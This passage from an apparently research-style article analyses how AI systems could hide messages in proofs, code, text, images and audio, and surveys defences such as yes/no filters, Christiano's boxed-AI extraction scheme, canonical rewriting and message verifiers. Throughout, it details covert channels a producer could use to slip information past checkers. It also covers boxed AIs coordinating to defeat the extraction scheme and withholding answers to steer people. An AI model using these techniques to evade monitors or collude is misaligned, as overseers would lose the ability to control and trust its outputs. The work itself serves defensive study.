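So one proof could carry 284 bits past the checker, enough for two 128-bit encryption keys. If the proofs also had to match the honest distribution exactly, each could carry about 98 bits on average. If a trusted generator wrote a thousand complete proofs and the untrusted part only picked one, the limit would be about ten bits.

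Adding the rows assumes that the choices are independent, so that every combination is valid. This assumption fails in real proofs. If the ten lemmas formed two chains of five, each lemma depending on the one before it, only 252 orders would work and the first row would fall to 8 bits. If the names came in eight groups of five and had to differ within each group, the second row would fall from 160 bits to 152. The strategy row adds its full 2 bits only if all four strategies leave equally many choices in the other rows. If one strategy leaves far more choices than the others, nearly all valid proofs use it.

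Each of these dependencies lowers the total by removing combinations, so 284 bits is an upper bound for the listed features even where the assumption fails. Omitting a feature, however, makes the total too low. The table leaves out comments, spacing, unused lemmas and the time of delivery, and a single unrestricted comment could hold more bits than all four rows combined. Looking for missing rows is therefore more useful than refining the count of lemma orders.

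The same table suggests that names are a good target for a defence, since renaming everything by a fixed rule would remove 160 of the 284 bits without changing the mathematics.

### Measurements on real proofs, text and programs

AI systems write proofs far longer than this one. Math Inc.'s work on sphere packing, for example, is about 200,000 lines of Lean, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). By comparison, *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) counts 28,031 lines in a project on Fermat's Last Theorem with 61 contributors. A single release can also contain many outputs. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code.

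Capacity depends on the entropy per token as well as the length, since a long file can be almost entirely predictable. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, measured this entropy for ordinary prose from three models with about seven billion parameters each. They gave the models general instructions and sampled from their unmodified probabilities. The entropy was 0.82 bits per token for Mistral, 1.56 for Qwen2 and 0.62 for Llama 3. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,768 could carry 15 bits, so having to look normal removes about 90% of the capacity for Qwen2 and about 95% for the other two.

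Pang and Bai then hid random messages in the models' text and recovered 0.79, 1.60 and 0.67 bits per token. At these rates, an 800-token answer from Mistral could hide over 600 bits. Two of the rates are slightly above the average entropies, which can happen because the texts varied from sample to sample. The rates were 98% to 99% of the maximum possible given the information in the texts that carried the messages. A trained detector did about as well as chance.

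In the same experiments, Meteor, a method from 2021, achieved only 54% to 63% of the maximum. An auditor who treated the best method known in 2021 as the limit would have underestimated the maximum by more than a third. The entropy is the upper bound on how much a sender can hide, and a measured hiding rate is only a lower bound.

*On the Naturalness of Software*, by Abram Hindle and colleagues (2012), is the classic comparison of code with English. It used simple statistical models to predict each token from the few before it. English prose averaged just under 8 bits per token, and Java programs much less, under 2 bits in some cases. *Natural Software Revisited*, by Musfiqur Rahman and colleagues (2019), traced much of the difference to punctuation such as semicolons and brackets, which is easy to predict. Modern models predict both kinds of text far better, so the old figures illustrate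 the contrast between code and English but don't estimate capacity. They also measure how well a model predicts human writing, whereas an auditor needs to know how much the producer's own writing varies.

The rate for Lean proofs will depend on the model and its settings. If the 200,000 lines of the sphere packing proof average 15 tokens each, the proof has three million tokens. At an assumed 0.1 bits per token, it could carry 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes, while looking normal. At Llama 3's rate for prose, it could carry about 230 kilobytes. Either amount is enough for many passwords and keys, but not for the weights of a large model.

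Compiled programs also contain free choices. In 2004 Rakan El-Khalil and Angelos Keromytis presented Hydan, a tool that hid data in program files by choosing between machine instructions with the same effect. It hid about one bit in every 110 bits of code, so a one-megabyte program could hold about 9 kilobytes. Hydan used only one kind of choice, so its rate understates how much a program can carry. A producer that writes the source code can also vary the algorithm, the order of the functions and everything else in the inventory.

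Research on watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that show which model wrote a text, is further evidence that code leaves less room than prose. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer and colleagues made a model slightly favour a pseudorandom part of its vocabulary at each step, so that a detector could count the favoured tokens. This works where several tokens are plausible. But nearly every token in the opening of a standard C loop is forced, so the preference either has no effect or breaks the code. In *Who Wrote This Code?* (2023), Taehyun Lee and colleagues therefore applied the watermark only at high-entropy tokens.

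Watermarks need much more entropy than other hidden messages, because they usually have to survive editing and use only a short key. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that even the densest schemes carry about one bit per 128 bits of entropy. Mistral's prose supplies that much entropy in about 160 tokens, and code with 0.1 bits per token supplies it in 1,280. A steganographic sender whose text arrives unchanged could put almost 128 bits in the same passage. So if a watermark fails in a piece of code, the code may still be able to carry a message.

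### Why a small valid set is hard to count

Proving that a task has only a few valid outputs is hard, because it requires showing that the checker would reject every other file. Finding two accepted proofs of a theorem shows only that it has at least two. There are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 1,000 characters in a 64-character alphabet, which is too many to try. Without a length limit, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Programs are no easier, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a program meets its specification.

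Counting the valid choices can be hard even for a single feature, such as the order of the lemmas. In 1991 Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved that counting the orders allowed by a set of dependencies belongs to a class of counting problems for which nobody expects a fast exact method. A computer can easily count the orders for ten lemmas, but not for ten thousand with complicated dependencies. The auditor can instead ignore the dependencies and count all possible orders, which gives a limit of about 118,000 bits for ten thousand lemmas. This limit is safe, because dependencies only rule orders out, but it may be far too high.

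Having few valid contents doesn't guarantee a small channel. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) argues that the idea that low-entropy output is safer is only partly correct, because the metadata, tool arguments and timing can still vary.

Estimating the entropy avoids the counting problem but can go wrong in other ways. Many models reason at length before they write the final file. By the time such a model starts on the proof, it may already have chosen the strategy and the names in its reasoning, so each token of the file is nearly certain given that reasoning. An auditor who adds up the entropy of the file's tokens, given the reasoning, leaves out those earlier choices and gets a figure that is too low.

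A worse mistake is to measure the suspect producer's own randomness. Suppose a producer has access to a confidential three-bit number and always delivers the proof with that number. It delivers the same proof every time it runs on the same data, so its measured entropy is zero, yet the proof reveals all three bits. The honest distribution has to come from a producer without access to the confidential data, such as a trusted model working on the same theorem. If the auditor has no such model, the only safe figure is the logarithm of the number of valid outputs, or of an upper bound on that number.

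## Accepting only a yes-or-no answer or the single valid answer

The strictest defences against hidden messages leave the producer no choice among valid outputs. If a user only wants to know whether a theorem is true, a filter can check the proof, report yes or no, and throw the proof away. A user who needs the solution itself can reject it unless it is the only one that meets the specification.

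Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, worked out a scheme of this kind long before AI systems could prove hard theorems. He imagined a hostile genie, far more intelligent than any human, that can communicate only through a filter. He wrote that if people ask it for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof might be valid and still encode a threat that tricks them into giving the genie more influence. AI has since helped prove that hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Alpöge's proof as "found with Anthropic's Claude".

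### One bit per question

Christiano's filter runs a proof checker on the file the producer submits, and reports yes if the file is a valid proof and no if it isn't. The person in charge promises to release the producer after a yes and destroy it after a no, and Christiano assumed that the producer cares about this more than anything else. The producer can't get a yes without a valid proof, so its only way to deceive anyone is to withhold a proof it has.

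The filter must also hide when the proof arrived. Christiano suggested accepting submissions for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reporting at the end of it. If the filter instead reported as soon as it had a valid proof, someone timing it to the nearest second could distinguish 601 outcomes (600 arrival times and a "no"), so the answer could carry log₂ 601, or about 9.2 bits. Long proofs also take longer to check, so the fixed period has to include checking time.

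With the timing fixed, each theorem carries at most one bit. The hundred theorems with eight proofs each could carry about 317 bits when the producer delivered its proofs, but now they can carry at most 100. The limit is lower still if the producer has to look honest. If an honest producer fails on 5% of such theorems, matching that failure rate limits the average to about 0.29 bits per theorem, or 29 bits for the hundred.

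### Extracting a four-bit solution

A yes doesn't reveal the proof, but a series of questions can. Christiano's method starts by asking for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until a producer finds one. The next questions determine the proof one bit at a time, asking whether there is a proof of that length that starts with 0, then, if so, whether there is one that starts with 00. Each question goes to a new producer. If all the producers are honest, the result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs they can find.

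Suppose a problem has four valid solutions, 0110, 0111, 1011 and 1101, and none shorter than four bits. A producer could send log₂ 4 = 2 bits if it could choose which one to deliver. The table shows the extraction with honest producers, and then with producers that all follow the rule "submit 1101 or nothing".

| Step | Honest producers | Producers that submit only 1101 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths 1, 2 and 3 | No to each | No to each |
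| Length 4 | Yes | Yes |
| First bit | Starts with 0? Yes | Starts with 0? No (false) |
| Second bit | Starts with 00? No, so 01 | Starts with 10? No (false), so 11 |
| Third bit | Starts with 010? No, so 011 | Starts with 110? Yes |
| Fourth bit | Is it 0110? Yes | Is it 1100? No, so 1101 |
| Result | 0110 | 1101 |

Each extraction takes eight questions, or two per bit. Honest producers have no influence over the result, because the questions determine which solution comes out. But two false answers can replace 0110 with 1101, and the filter can't detect them, since deliberate and honest failures look the same. Producers can steer the extraction to any of the four solutions this way, so they can again send the full two bits.

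The producers don't need to communicate during the extraction. They only need to share a rule, since they can tell from the questions how earlier producers answered. For example, a producer asked "Starts with 110?" can infer that nobody submitted a solution starting with 0 or 10.

### Fewer questions, and a more fragile result

Asking two questions per bit is far too slow for a large proof. On November 25, 2026, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines. If we assume 40 characters per line, the proof contains about 24 million bits, which would take about 49 million questions to extract. Jay (2026) says in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that building this version takes one to two hours on a 12-core machine. At an hour per question, the extraction would take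 about 5,500 years.

Christiano also described a much faster method, which would need about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. It first finds the length by binary search, halving the range of possible lengths with each question. This takes 40 questions, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. The questioner then adds enough random constraints to leave only one proof, each constraint being satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. If there are N proofs and k constraints, about N/2ᵏ proofs remain, so the right number of constraints is close to log₂ N. Another binary search finds this number in at most 40 questions.

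In the four-bit example, log₂ 4 = 2, so two constraints should be about right. Suppose coin tosses produce the constraints "the second and fourth bits are equal" and "the first and fourth bits differ". The only valid solution that satisfies both is 0111. The filter can now let the producer's whole solution through, because it would accept no other.

Christiano thought the argument probably came from the computer scientist Vijay Vazirani, who proved a theorem of this kind with Leslie Valiant in the 1980s. With a suitable number of parity constraints like the two above, a random draw leaves exactly one solution with probability at least 3/16, so the questioner may have to draw several times. The producer's task is also harder, because a system that knows one good proof may be unable to find another that satisfies the constraints.

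Its greater weakness is that a single false answer can do far more damage. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ proofs, and the questioner searches for the right number of constraints between 0 and 1,023. The questioner first asks for a proof that satisfies 512 constraints. If a producer has one but withholds it, the search will end at 511 constraints or fewer. At 511, about 2⁴⁸⁹ proofs remain, but the questioner believes that only one does and lets the whole proof through, so the last producer can send 489 bits. The questioner could test this belief by asking for two different proofs that satisfy all the constraints, but a producer could withhold those as well.

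### Why Christiano gave up the scheme

Christiano's defence against false answers was to threaten to destroy any producer that withheld a solution, since that producer would gain nothing if a later one escaped. In the comments on his post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that producers in separate boxes could still cooperate. Each could predict that the others were in a similar situation, and all could settle on the same plan without communicating.

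Christiano and a commenter called jimrandomh replied that producers need a reason to cooperate, and that if each puts its own survival first, no plan can benefit one that sacrifices itself. A reader called nshepperd gave a counterexample in which one producer wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets. They could release only a proof containing a message that leads people to build an unconfined AI, which would then make some of each. If every producer valued its share more than it feared destruction, they would all cooperate. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme, but he thought it possible to design an AI that didn't value the future that way, such as one that cares only about whether someone presses a reward button before a punishment button.

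The commenter cousin_it raised a different problem. An AI that considers many possible worlds outside its box can behave strangely, for instance by conspiring with other AIs whose existence it has only inferred. Christiano later added a similar example to the post. An AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if it holds back.

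About two years later, Wei Dai pointed Christiano to a thought experiment in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Because the millionth digit of pi is odd, an AI that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple AI now asks for control. Before they knew the digit, both AIs would have gained by agreeing to swap, since each would have exchanged a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ of the items it wants for a 50% chance of 10²⁰. An AI that honours such agreements hands over its universe, even though it now knows that it will get nothing in return.

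Dai suggested that the producers might do the same. Before searching for a proof, a producer doesn't know whether it will have to sacrifice itself or will benefit, so it might commit to a joint plan and keep to it after finding out. Christiano accepted that his scheme failed, and the post now carries the note "This scheme doesn't work at all."

These objections don't establish that real AI systems would coordinate in this way, since nobody in the exchange had experimental evidence and the producers were idealised agents with fixed goals. But Christiano needed to prove that they wouldn't coordinate, and he had no way to prove what a rational agent will do. The claim that nobody influenced the extracted proof depends on the producer's motives, but the one-bit limit on each answer doesn't. An auditor should therefore count every unproved "no" as the producer's free choice.

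Even a successful extraction would remove only the producer's influence over which solution comes out. Christiano noted that a typical solution might still be dangerous, for example if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity.

### The provability oracle

Without the extraction, only the answer remains. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an undated page by Yudkowsky and others, presents this design in a dialogue. Alice proposes sealing an AI that only answers questions in a chamber on the Moon, and Bob keeps finding ways it could cause harm. Even an AI that only says which of two policies is better could use its answers to steer people towards building a hostile AI. In Alice's final version, people choose a theorem in advance, the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms (the standard foundation of mathematics), and a verifier outputs only 0 or 1 before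 thermite destroys the equipment.

Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but calls it "useless". He is thinking of AI safety research, where people rarely know which theorem they need and most of the work is thinking up the theorems. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well, and Bob answers that this would give it a rich output channel again.

Bob's verdict is too harsh for much of ordinary verification, where people do know the theorem. If engineers want to know whether a program they wrote meets its specification, a yes is enough, and the AI can't use the program's names or structure to send a message because the engineers chose them. A yes can also settle whether a chip design has a certain flaw, or whether a conjecture is safe to build on. But if the AI has to write the program, a yes confirms only that it has found one.

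Mathematicians usually want more than a yes-or-no answer. They now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not the "hows" or "whys", as Romero (2026) writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The released files at least let them look for an explanation. Within two days, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements still to be proved in ordinary mathematical language. This would have been impossible if a filter had discarded the proof.

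Discarding the proof also means that outsiders can't check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied partly on dozens of people who compiled the Riemann code and obtained the same exported proof. If the filter outputs only a yes, everyone has to trust the filter. In the discussion of Christiano's post, jimrandomh said that bug-free proof checkers already existed, while jsteinhardt estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. Events in 2026 supported jsteinhardt's more cautious view. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, found with the help of powerful AI models. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

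A filter can run several checkers, but it should report only whether all of them accept. Six separate verdicts could carry up to six bits if the producer knew of files that some checkers accept and others reject.

### Withheld answers

The filter doesn't stop an AI from choosing which theorems on a list to prove. If it can prove m of them, it can choose any of 2ᵐ sets of successes and so send m bits. Even one bit can matter a great deal if an important decision depends on it. The effect can also build up when people choose each question based on earlier answers. A research group that drops an approach after a "no" will ask different questions afterward, and 20 yes-or-no answers allow about a million different sequences. An unsigned comment on the provability oracle makes the same point, that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble even if nobody sees its proofs.

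People can reduce this influence by fixing the list of questions in advance. The answers can still carry a message to someone who reads them, but they no longer affect what people ask next. Fixing the questions seriously limits research, because the next useful question usually depends on the last answer.

Another option is to give the same theorem to several unrelated AI systems and report yes if any of them proves it. A false "no" then requires every system that could prove the theorem to withhold its proof. This helps against a single bad producer, but it helps less if the systems share training data or a developer, since they may share a rule for when to withhold a proof.

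### Evidence that no other answer exists

The extraction would be much safer if a producer also had to prove each "no". A commenter called apophenia pointed out that, in Christiano's scheme, a producer can prove that a solution exists by submitting it, but has nothing comparable to submit when no solution exists. The same is true of the claim that no shorter proof exists, which covers every shorter file.

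Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, proposed that the producer submit its solution with a proof that the solution is the shortest, and that the filter check both but release only the solution. Christiano doubted that even a very intelligent AI could supply such a proof. Most computer scientists believe that statements of this kind don't always have short proofs. The alternative of trying every shorter file becomes impractical for proofs of more than about 70 bits.

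A later version of the oracle replaces the written proof with an interactive one, in which the verifier asks the producer a series of randomly chosen questions. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to prove "no solution exists" like this. The verifier turns the specification into a polynomial g with one variable for each bit of the solution. For strings of 0s and 1s, g equals 1 if the string is a solution and 0 otherwise. If there are n bits, the claim to prove is

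Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ strings.

The verifier can't add up so many terms itself, so it proceeds one variable at a time:

1. The producer sends a polynomial s(t), which should equal the sum of g over all the other variables when the first variable is t.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total, 0.
3. The verifier picks a random number r and asks the producer to prove that s(r) is correct, using the same procedure on the second variable.
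4. After n rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier computes g once and compares the result with the producer's last claim.

If a solution does exist, the producer must send a wrong polynomial in the first round to pass the check. A wrong polynomial of degree d agrees with the right one at at most d points, so a random r almost always leaves the producer with another false claim to defend. In arithmetic modulo a prime p larger than 2ⁿ, a dishonest producer succeeds with probability at most nd/p.

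Adi Shamir extended the method in the same year to every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes finding the shortest, alphabetically first solution. The producer's messages go only to the verifier inside the box, so they can't carry information out of it. A false "no" like the two in the four-bit example would fail the check, and the producer's only choice would be whether to cooperate.

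A producer can still send information by choosing when to stop cooperating, if the box reveals where the extraction stopped. In the eight-question extraction, the producer could stop at any of the eight questions or complete all of them, so outsiders could distinguish nine outcomes, or about 3.2 bits. That is more than the two bits available from choosing freely among the four solutions. If the box reports only the final solution or "failed", the limit is one bit.

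The producer does most of the computation. In the standard protocol, an honest producer has to add up g over all 2ⁿ strings. This is trivial for four bits, but 100 bits take about 10³⁰ additions, and even a short Lean proof has thousands of bits. An AI might find a shortcut for a particular problem, but nobody knows one that works in general. Interactive proofs can therefore remove the producer's choice in principle, but they don't provide a practical way to extract large proofs.

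The Riemann proof shows that a valid proof can be far longer than the shortest one. Jay reports that an automatic tool for deleting unused code could remove only about 8% of the original, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Anthropic's complete rewrite was more than 200 times shorter than the original, and Rubinstein found that it proved exactly the same five theorems. Nobody has shown that 76,000 lines is the minimum. No checker could have enforced a rule requiring the shortest proof on November 20.

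Many other tasks have a single valid answer that is easy to check. A whole number has only one set of prime factors, so a producer asked to factor it can choose only their order, and requiring ascending order removes that choice. A list of numbers has only one sorted version. For such tasks, the auditor can require a proof in Lean that any two outputs meeting the specification are identical. The AI may write this proof as long as the filter discards it after checking, since the proof could itself carry a message.

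The same approach works for some programs if people need only their results. If an AI's sorting program runs inside the box and only the sorted list comes out, at a fixed time, people outside can't tell which correct program the AI chose. People who need the program or proof itself usually can't require a unique one, but they can rewrite the submitted one into a standard form.

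## Rewriting proofs and programs into a standard form

A trusted program can rewrite all equivalent outputs into one agreed version, called the standard form. The eight proofs in the earlier example differed only in the order of two lemmas, one variable name and one closing tactic. If the program sorts the lemmas, renames the variable and chooses the tactic itself, all eight proofs become the same file, and the producer can no longer use those differences to send three bits.

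Rewriting into a standard form works only if all equivalent versions produce the same file. Anything a trusted program later computes from that file alone is as safe as the file. For example, a trusted language model could add readable names and comments to a rewritten proof, as long as it never sees the producer's names and comments.

### Dalrymple's sequence of options

In 2024 the discussion under an online post, *proveably safe self driving cars*, turned to steganography. One participant argued that a gate between an AI system and the world should be able to detect any message that an outside receiver could read. That isn't so if the sender and receiver share a key that the gate lacks. The same participant also wanted formal guarantees that outputs are as simple as possible, and tagged David Dalrymple, who ran the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA. Dalrymple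 replied that he was already thinking about this, and went through the options from easiest to hardest:

1. Require an output that is provably the only one meeting the specification.
2. If the valid outputs differ only by symmetries, such as the order of their parts, rewrite them all to one representative.
3. If rewriting is hard, keep the solution in the box and let users query it without seeing it.
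4. If the valid solutions really do behave differently, prove an upper limit on how many different behaviours there are.

If too many behaviours remain even then, he would limit the entropy of the producer's choice among them, with the help of certified randomness.

The third option needs a rule about which queries to allow. Suppose the box holds a delivery plan, and the order in which the file lists the routes doesn't matter. "Does one van serve both Oak Street and Elm Street?" has the same answer for every ordering. But the answer to "Which route comes first in the file?" depends on the order, so it could carry a message. Dalrymple would make users prove that each query gives the same answer for all equivalent solutions. Lean already has such a rule for quotient types. Anyone who defines a function on a class of equivalent objects must prove that it gives the same result for all of them.

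For the fourth option, suppose a scheduling program has 1,000 possible inputs and four acceptable answers to each. It then has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable behaviours, so someone who can read the whole program could receive 2,000 bits. If they can only query it, once a day, they receive at most two bits a day, which Dalrymple thought might be tolerable. Requiring the program to always give the alphabetically first acceptable answer would remove those two bits as well, but the checker would need a proof that no earlier answer is acceptable.

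### Cleaning up a proof

The easiest starting point for a Lean proof is the exported proof terms rather than the source, because the export omits comments and spacing. Lean also refers to a bound variable by counting outward to the place that introduces it, so renaming the variable doesn't change the term's structure. But Lean keeps the producer's variable names for display and includes them in the export, so the rewriter has to overwrite them.

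The rewriter can replace each lemma's name with a hash of its statement, starting with the lemmas that mention only library definitions. It then deletes every lemma that the final theorem doesn't use. To order the rest, it repeatedly places the lemma with the smallest hash among those whose dependencies are already in place.

The rewriter has to rename the lemmas before sorting them. If it first sorted them alphabetically by the producer's names, the producer could pick names that gave the order it wanted. Renaming would then remove the names but keep that order, which could carry up to 21.8 bits in the sample proof from the section on capacity.

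The table below follows that proof through the whole procedure.

| Stage | Order | Names | Tactics | Strategy | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 21.8 | 160 | 100 | 2 | 284 |
| After renaming | 21.8 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 124 |
| After sorting | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| After a trusted prover rebuilds the steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the producer also has to look honest, its average capacity falls from about 98 bits to 47 after renaming and sorting, and to about 0.2 after rebuilding.

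Rebuilding discards the producer's tactics and keeps only the statements of its lemmas. A trusted prover then proves each statement again, trying its methods and library theorems in a fixed order and keeping the first that works. Two producers that submit the same statements therefore get the same proof. Any limit on the search should count computation steps rather than seconds, because a busy machine could otherwise change the result.

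The trusted prover can be much weaker than the producer, since finding the right lemmas is often the hard part, but it will sometimes fail. Suppose it can rebuild only 90 of the sample proof's 100 steps, and the auditor keeps the producer's tactics for the other ten. Those steps can still carry ten bits, so the total is 12 bits rather than 2. The auditor could instead ask the producer for hints, but a hint that names one of a thousand library theorems can carry about ten bits.

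The figure of 2 bits also assumes that each strategy fixes the statements of its lemmas. In practice, a producer can write a > b or b < a, or add an assumption that the proof doesn't need. A rewriter can write all inequalities in the same direction and drop assumptions that the trusted prover doesn't need, but no rewriter recognises every pair of equivalent statements. Even if one did, the choice of strategy would remain, because induction and contradiction give different arguments, and anyone who wants to read the argument gets the one the producer picked.

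Lean can check the rewritten proof, so nobody has to trust the rewriter's mathematics. But a rewriter that cooperates with the producer could pass on the producer's hidden message. Anthropic's shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't count as a trusted rebuilding: Claude helped write both the original and the shortened version.

### Using a theorem without its proof

People who only want to build on a theorem don't need its proof in any form. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, a rule called proof irrelevance, so the producer's choice of proof can't affect later theorems that cite the result.

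A trusted server could check the proof, delete it, and publish the statement with a signed note that Lean accepted it. Others could then add the statement to their own files as an assumption. The producer would still control whether the theorem appears, as with a yes-or-no filter, but nothing else, and everyone would still have to trust the server.

Proof irrelevance covers propositions but not data. A proof that some seven-digit prime exists may use a particular prime, but a Lean program can't extract that prime from the proof. Lean's axiom of choice can turn the statement into a definite but unspecified prime, which is the same whichever proof the producer gave. If the specification requires a seven-digit prime and a proof that it is one, the prime is data. There are 586,081 seven-digit primes, so the producer's choice can carry about 19 bits. Requiring the smallest one removes that choice.

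### Why programs have no perfect standard form

Programs can be cleaned in the same way. An automatic formatter sets the spacing and line breaks by a fixed rule, and a renaming tool replaces every name that the specification doesn't fix. Compiling the source with a trusted compiler removes more, because the compiler drops the comments and chooses the machine instructions itself. Hydan used that choice of instructions to hide data. The debugging information must also be removed, because it can contain the original names. Compilation usually preserves the algorithm, the constants and the text of error messages, and often the order of the functions.

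No program can rewrite every program into a standard form that is the same for all equivalent programs. Such a rewriter would let anyone decide whether two programs are equivalent by rewriting both and comparing the results. That would also let them decide whether any given program P finishes. Let A be the program that, given a number n, runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't, and let B be the program that always returns 0. Both A and B always stop, and they agree on every input exactly when P never finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes.

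An imperfect rewriter is still useful, because each equivalence it detects lowers the capacity for hidden messages. For small components, the rewriter can be perfect. A function of ten yes-or-no inputs can be written as a table of 1,024 answers, which serves as its standard form. This is impractical for larger functions, since a table for 100 inputs would have about 10³⁰ rows.

Merging all equivalent programs can also lose properties the user wanted, such as speed. Insertion sort and merge sort return the same lists, but on a million items in random order, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. If the user cares about speed, the specification has to limit the running time, and the producer can then choose among the algorithms that are fast enough.

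### Adding up what agents can leak

AI agents that send each other plans and tool calls can write every message in more than one way. Tailor proposes a protocol in which a small verifier admits a message only if it is in standard form and meets a fixed policy. The verifier fixes the order of fields, the precision of numbers and the way agents write tool calls. For instance, if "report" and "notify" mean the same action, it accepts only one of them.

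Tailor then derives a limit on the total leakage. Let S be the secret, T the sequence of admitted messages, A the information that the agents are allowed to use, and R public randomness. Let Zₜ be the content chosen for message t, before a fixed procedure turns it into text, and let Cₜ stand for A, R and all earlier messages. Then

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ Lₜ.

The left side is the number of bits the messages reveal about the secret to someone who already knows A and R. The first sum covers the choice of content. The second covers the residual channels, which the verifier doesn't fully control. Each Lₜ is the sum of the declared allowances for timing, tool calls, the division of text into tokens, and effects on the environment. If each message can reveal at most two bits through its content and has allowances totaling half a bit, a hundred messages can reveal at most 250 bits.

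The theorem holds because information adds up from message to message, and a message computed from its content and the residual channels can't reveal more than those two together. But the theorem takes the allowances as given, so an auditor who declares zero bits for timing without measuring it lowers the total without improving security. Tailor's other formula, which relates leakage to usefulness, is the same inequality with its terms regrouped, so it doesn't tighten the limit.

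If the policy accepts M different plans and the sender can choose freely among them, the choice leaks log₂ M bits, however strictly the verifier controls the format. Tailor presents this as a lower bound, but M options can't carry more than that, so it is the exact capacity when the receiver reads the choice without error. The sample proof has four strategies, so the choice among them can leak 2 bits.

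The strict version of the protocol attaches a cryptographic proof to each message to show that the sender followed the rules. Creating these proofs is slow, with a median time of 27.53 seconds per message. A faster version attaches a proof to only about one in six messages, and the median time for the others is 0.327 milliseconds. The verifier still checks the format of messages without a proof, but the assurance is weaker.

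### Why a failed decoder proves little

Tailor also tested whether decoders could recover the secret from admitted messages. A decoder's advantage is its probability of guessing the secret correctly, minus the probability of being correct by always guessing the most common value. The highest advantage in the strict tests was zero.

Messages can leak information even when the advantage is zero. Suppose a secret is "yes" 10% of the time. A fifth of messages raise the probability of "yes" to 40%, and the rest lower it to 2.5%. The best guess is "no" in both cases, so no decoder can do better than always guessing "no". But each message reveals about 0.14 bits on average, and these add up over many messages about the same secret.

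Tailor's own results contain a similar mismatch. Against an attacker that searched for better encodings, the highest decoder advantage was only 0.05, while the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits (log₂ 6), the most that a choice among six options can carry. The two figures may come from different runs, but an auditor who saw only the decoder advantage would think the channel was almost closed.

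Results also vary with the task and the decoder. In tests with small open models, the average advantage was about 0.35 for planning and negotiation but only 0.02 for summarisation, so an overall average would hide the worst cases. A stronger decoder might do better on any of these tasks. Tailor therefore treats decoder results as evidence and bases the guarantee on the theorem and its conditions.

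The comparison between defences is more informative because they all faced the same tests. The decoders had an average advantage of 0.315 on ordinary messages. Paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.241, while a fixed message format lowered it to 0.000 and raised the usefulness score from 0.705 to 0.900. A fixed format therefore looks like a better choice than paraphrased free text where the task allows it.

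### Text, images and audio

Metere measured how much hidden information survives rewriting in several media. He tested fifteen working encoders, each with a matching decoder, and estimated how much the recovered bits revealed about the hidden ones. With every defence switched on, fourteen of the fifteen encoders transmitted nothing. The text tests used only 20 to 40 trials per channel, and Metere was testing his own company's product.

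The default setting for text is much weaker, because it avoids changes that might disturb ordinary messages. It removes invisible characters and look-alike letters and puts data fields in a fixed order. The system logged every message hidden in spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms or blocks of encoded data, but let them all through in full.

For images, the rewriter reduces each colour value from 256 levels to 64. This erases messages in the two lowest bits, whereas 128 levels would erase only the lowest. Metere acknowledges that a message in the third-lowest bit would survive. Three colours at 64 levels each still give a pixel 2¹⁸ possible values, so a 128-by-128-pixel image could carry up to 294,912 bits if it didn't have to look like anything. The measured zero therefore applies only to the encoders tested and is not an upper limit on what an image can carry.

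The only encoder that still worked used the average brightness of each image. Making all images equally bright would ruin them, so Metere's rewriter rounds the average brightness to one of eight levels, which still lets each image carry up to three hidden bits.

The order of images in a batch can also carry a message. Four images have 24 possible orders, enough to encode about 4.6 bits. Metere removes this choice by sorting the images by hash. The hashes should come from the rewritten images, because a producer could otherwise control the order by changing details in the originals that the rewriter later erases.

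For audio, the rewriter removes frequencies outside the range of human hearing, as well as sounds far quieter than the loudest one. This reduced the receivers' accuracy from nearly 100% to between 51% and 53%, about the same as guessing. The rewriter can't reliably remove data encoded as audible tones, because no filter can always tell these from music. Metere proposes letting media through unchanged only if a trusted program has signed them. However, an attacker who takes over that program can use it to sign anything until it restarts.

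### How rewriting fails

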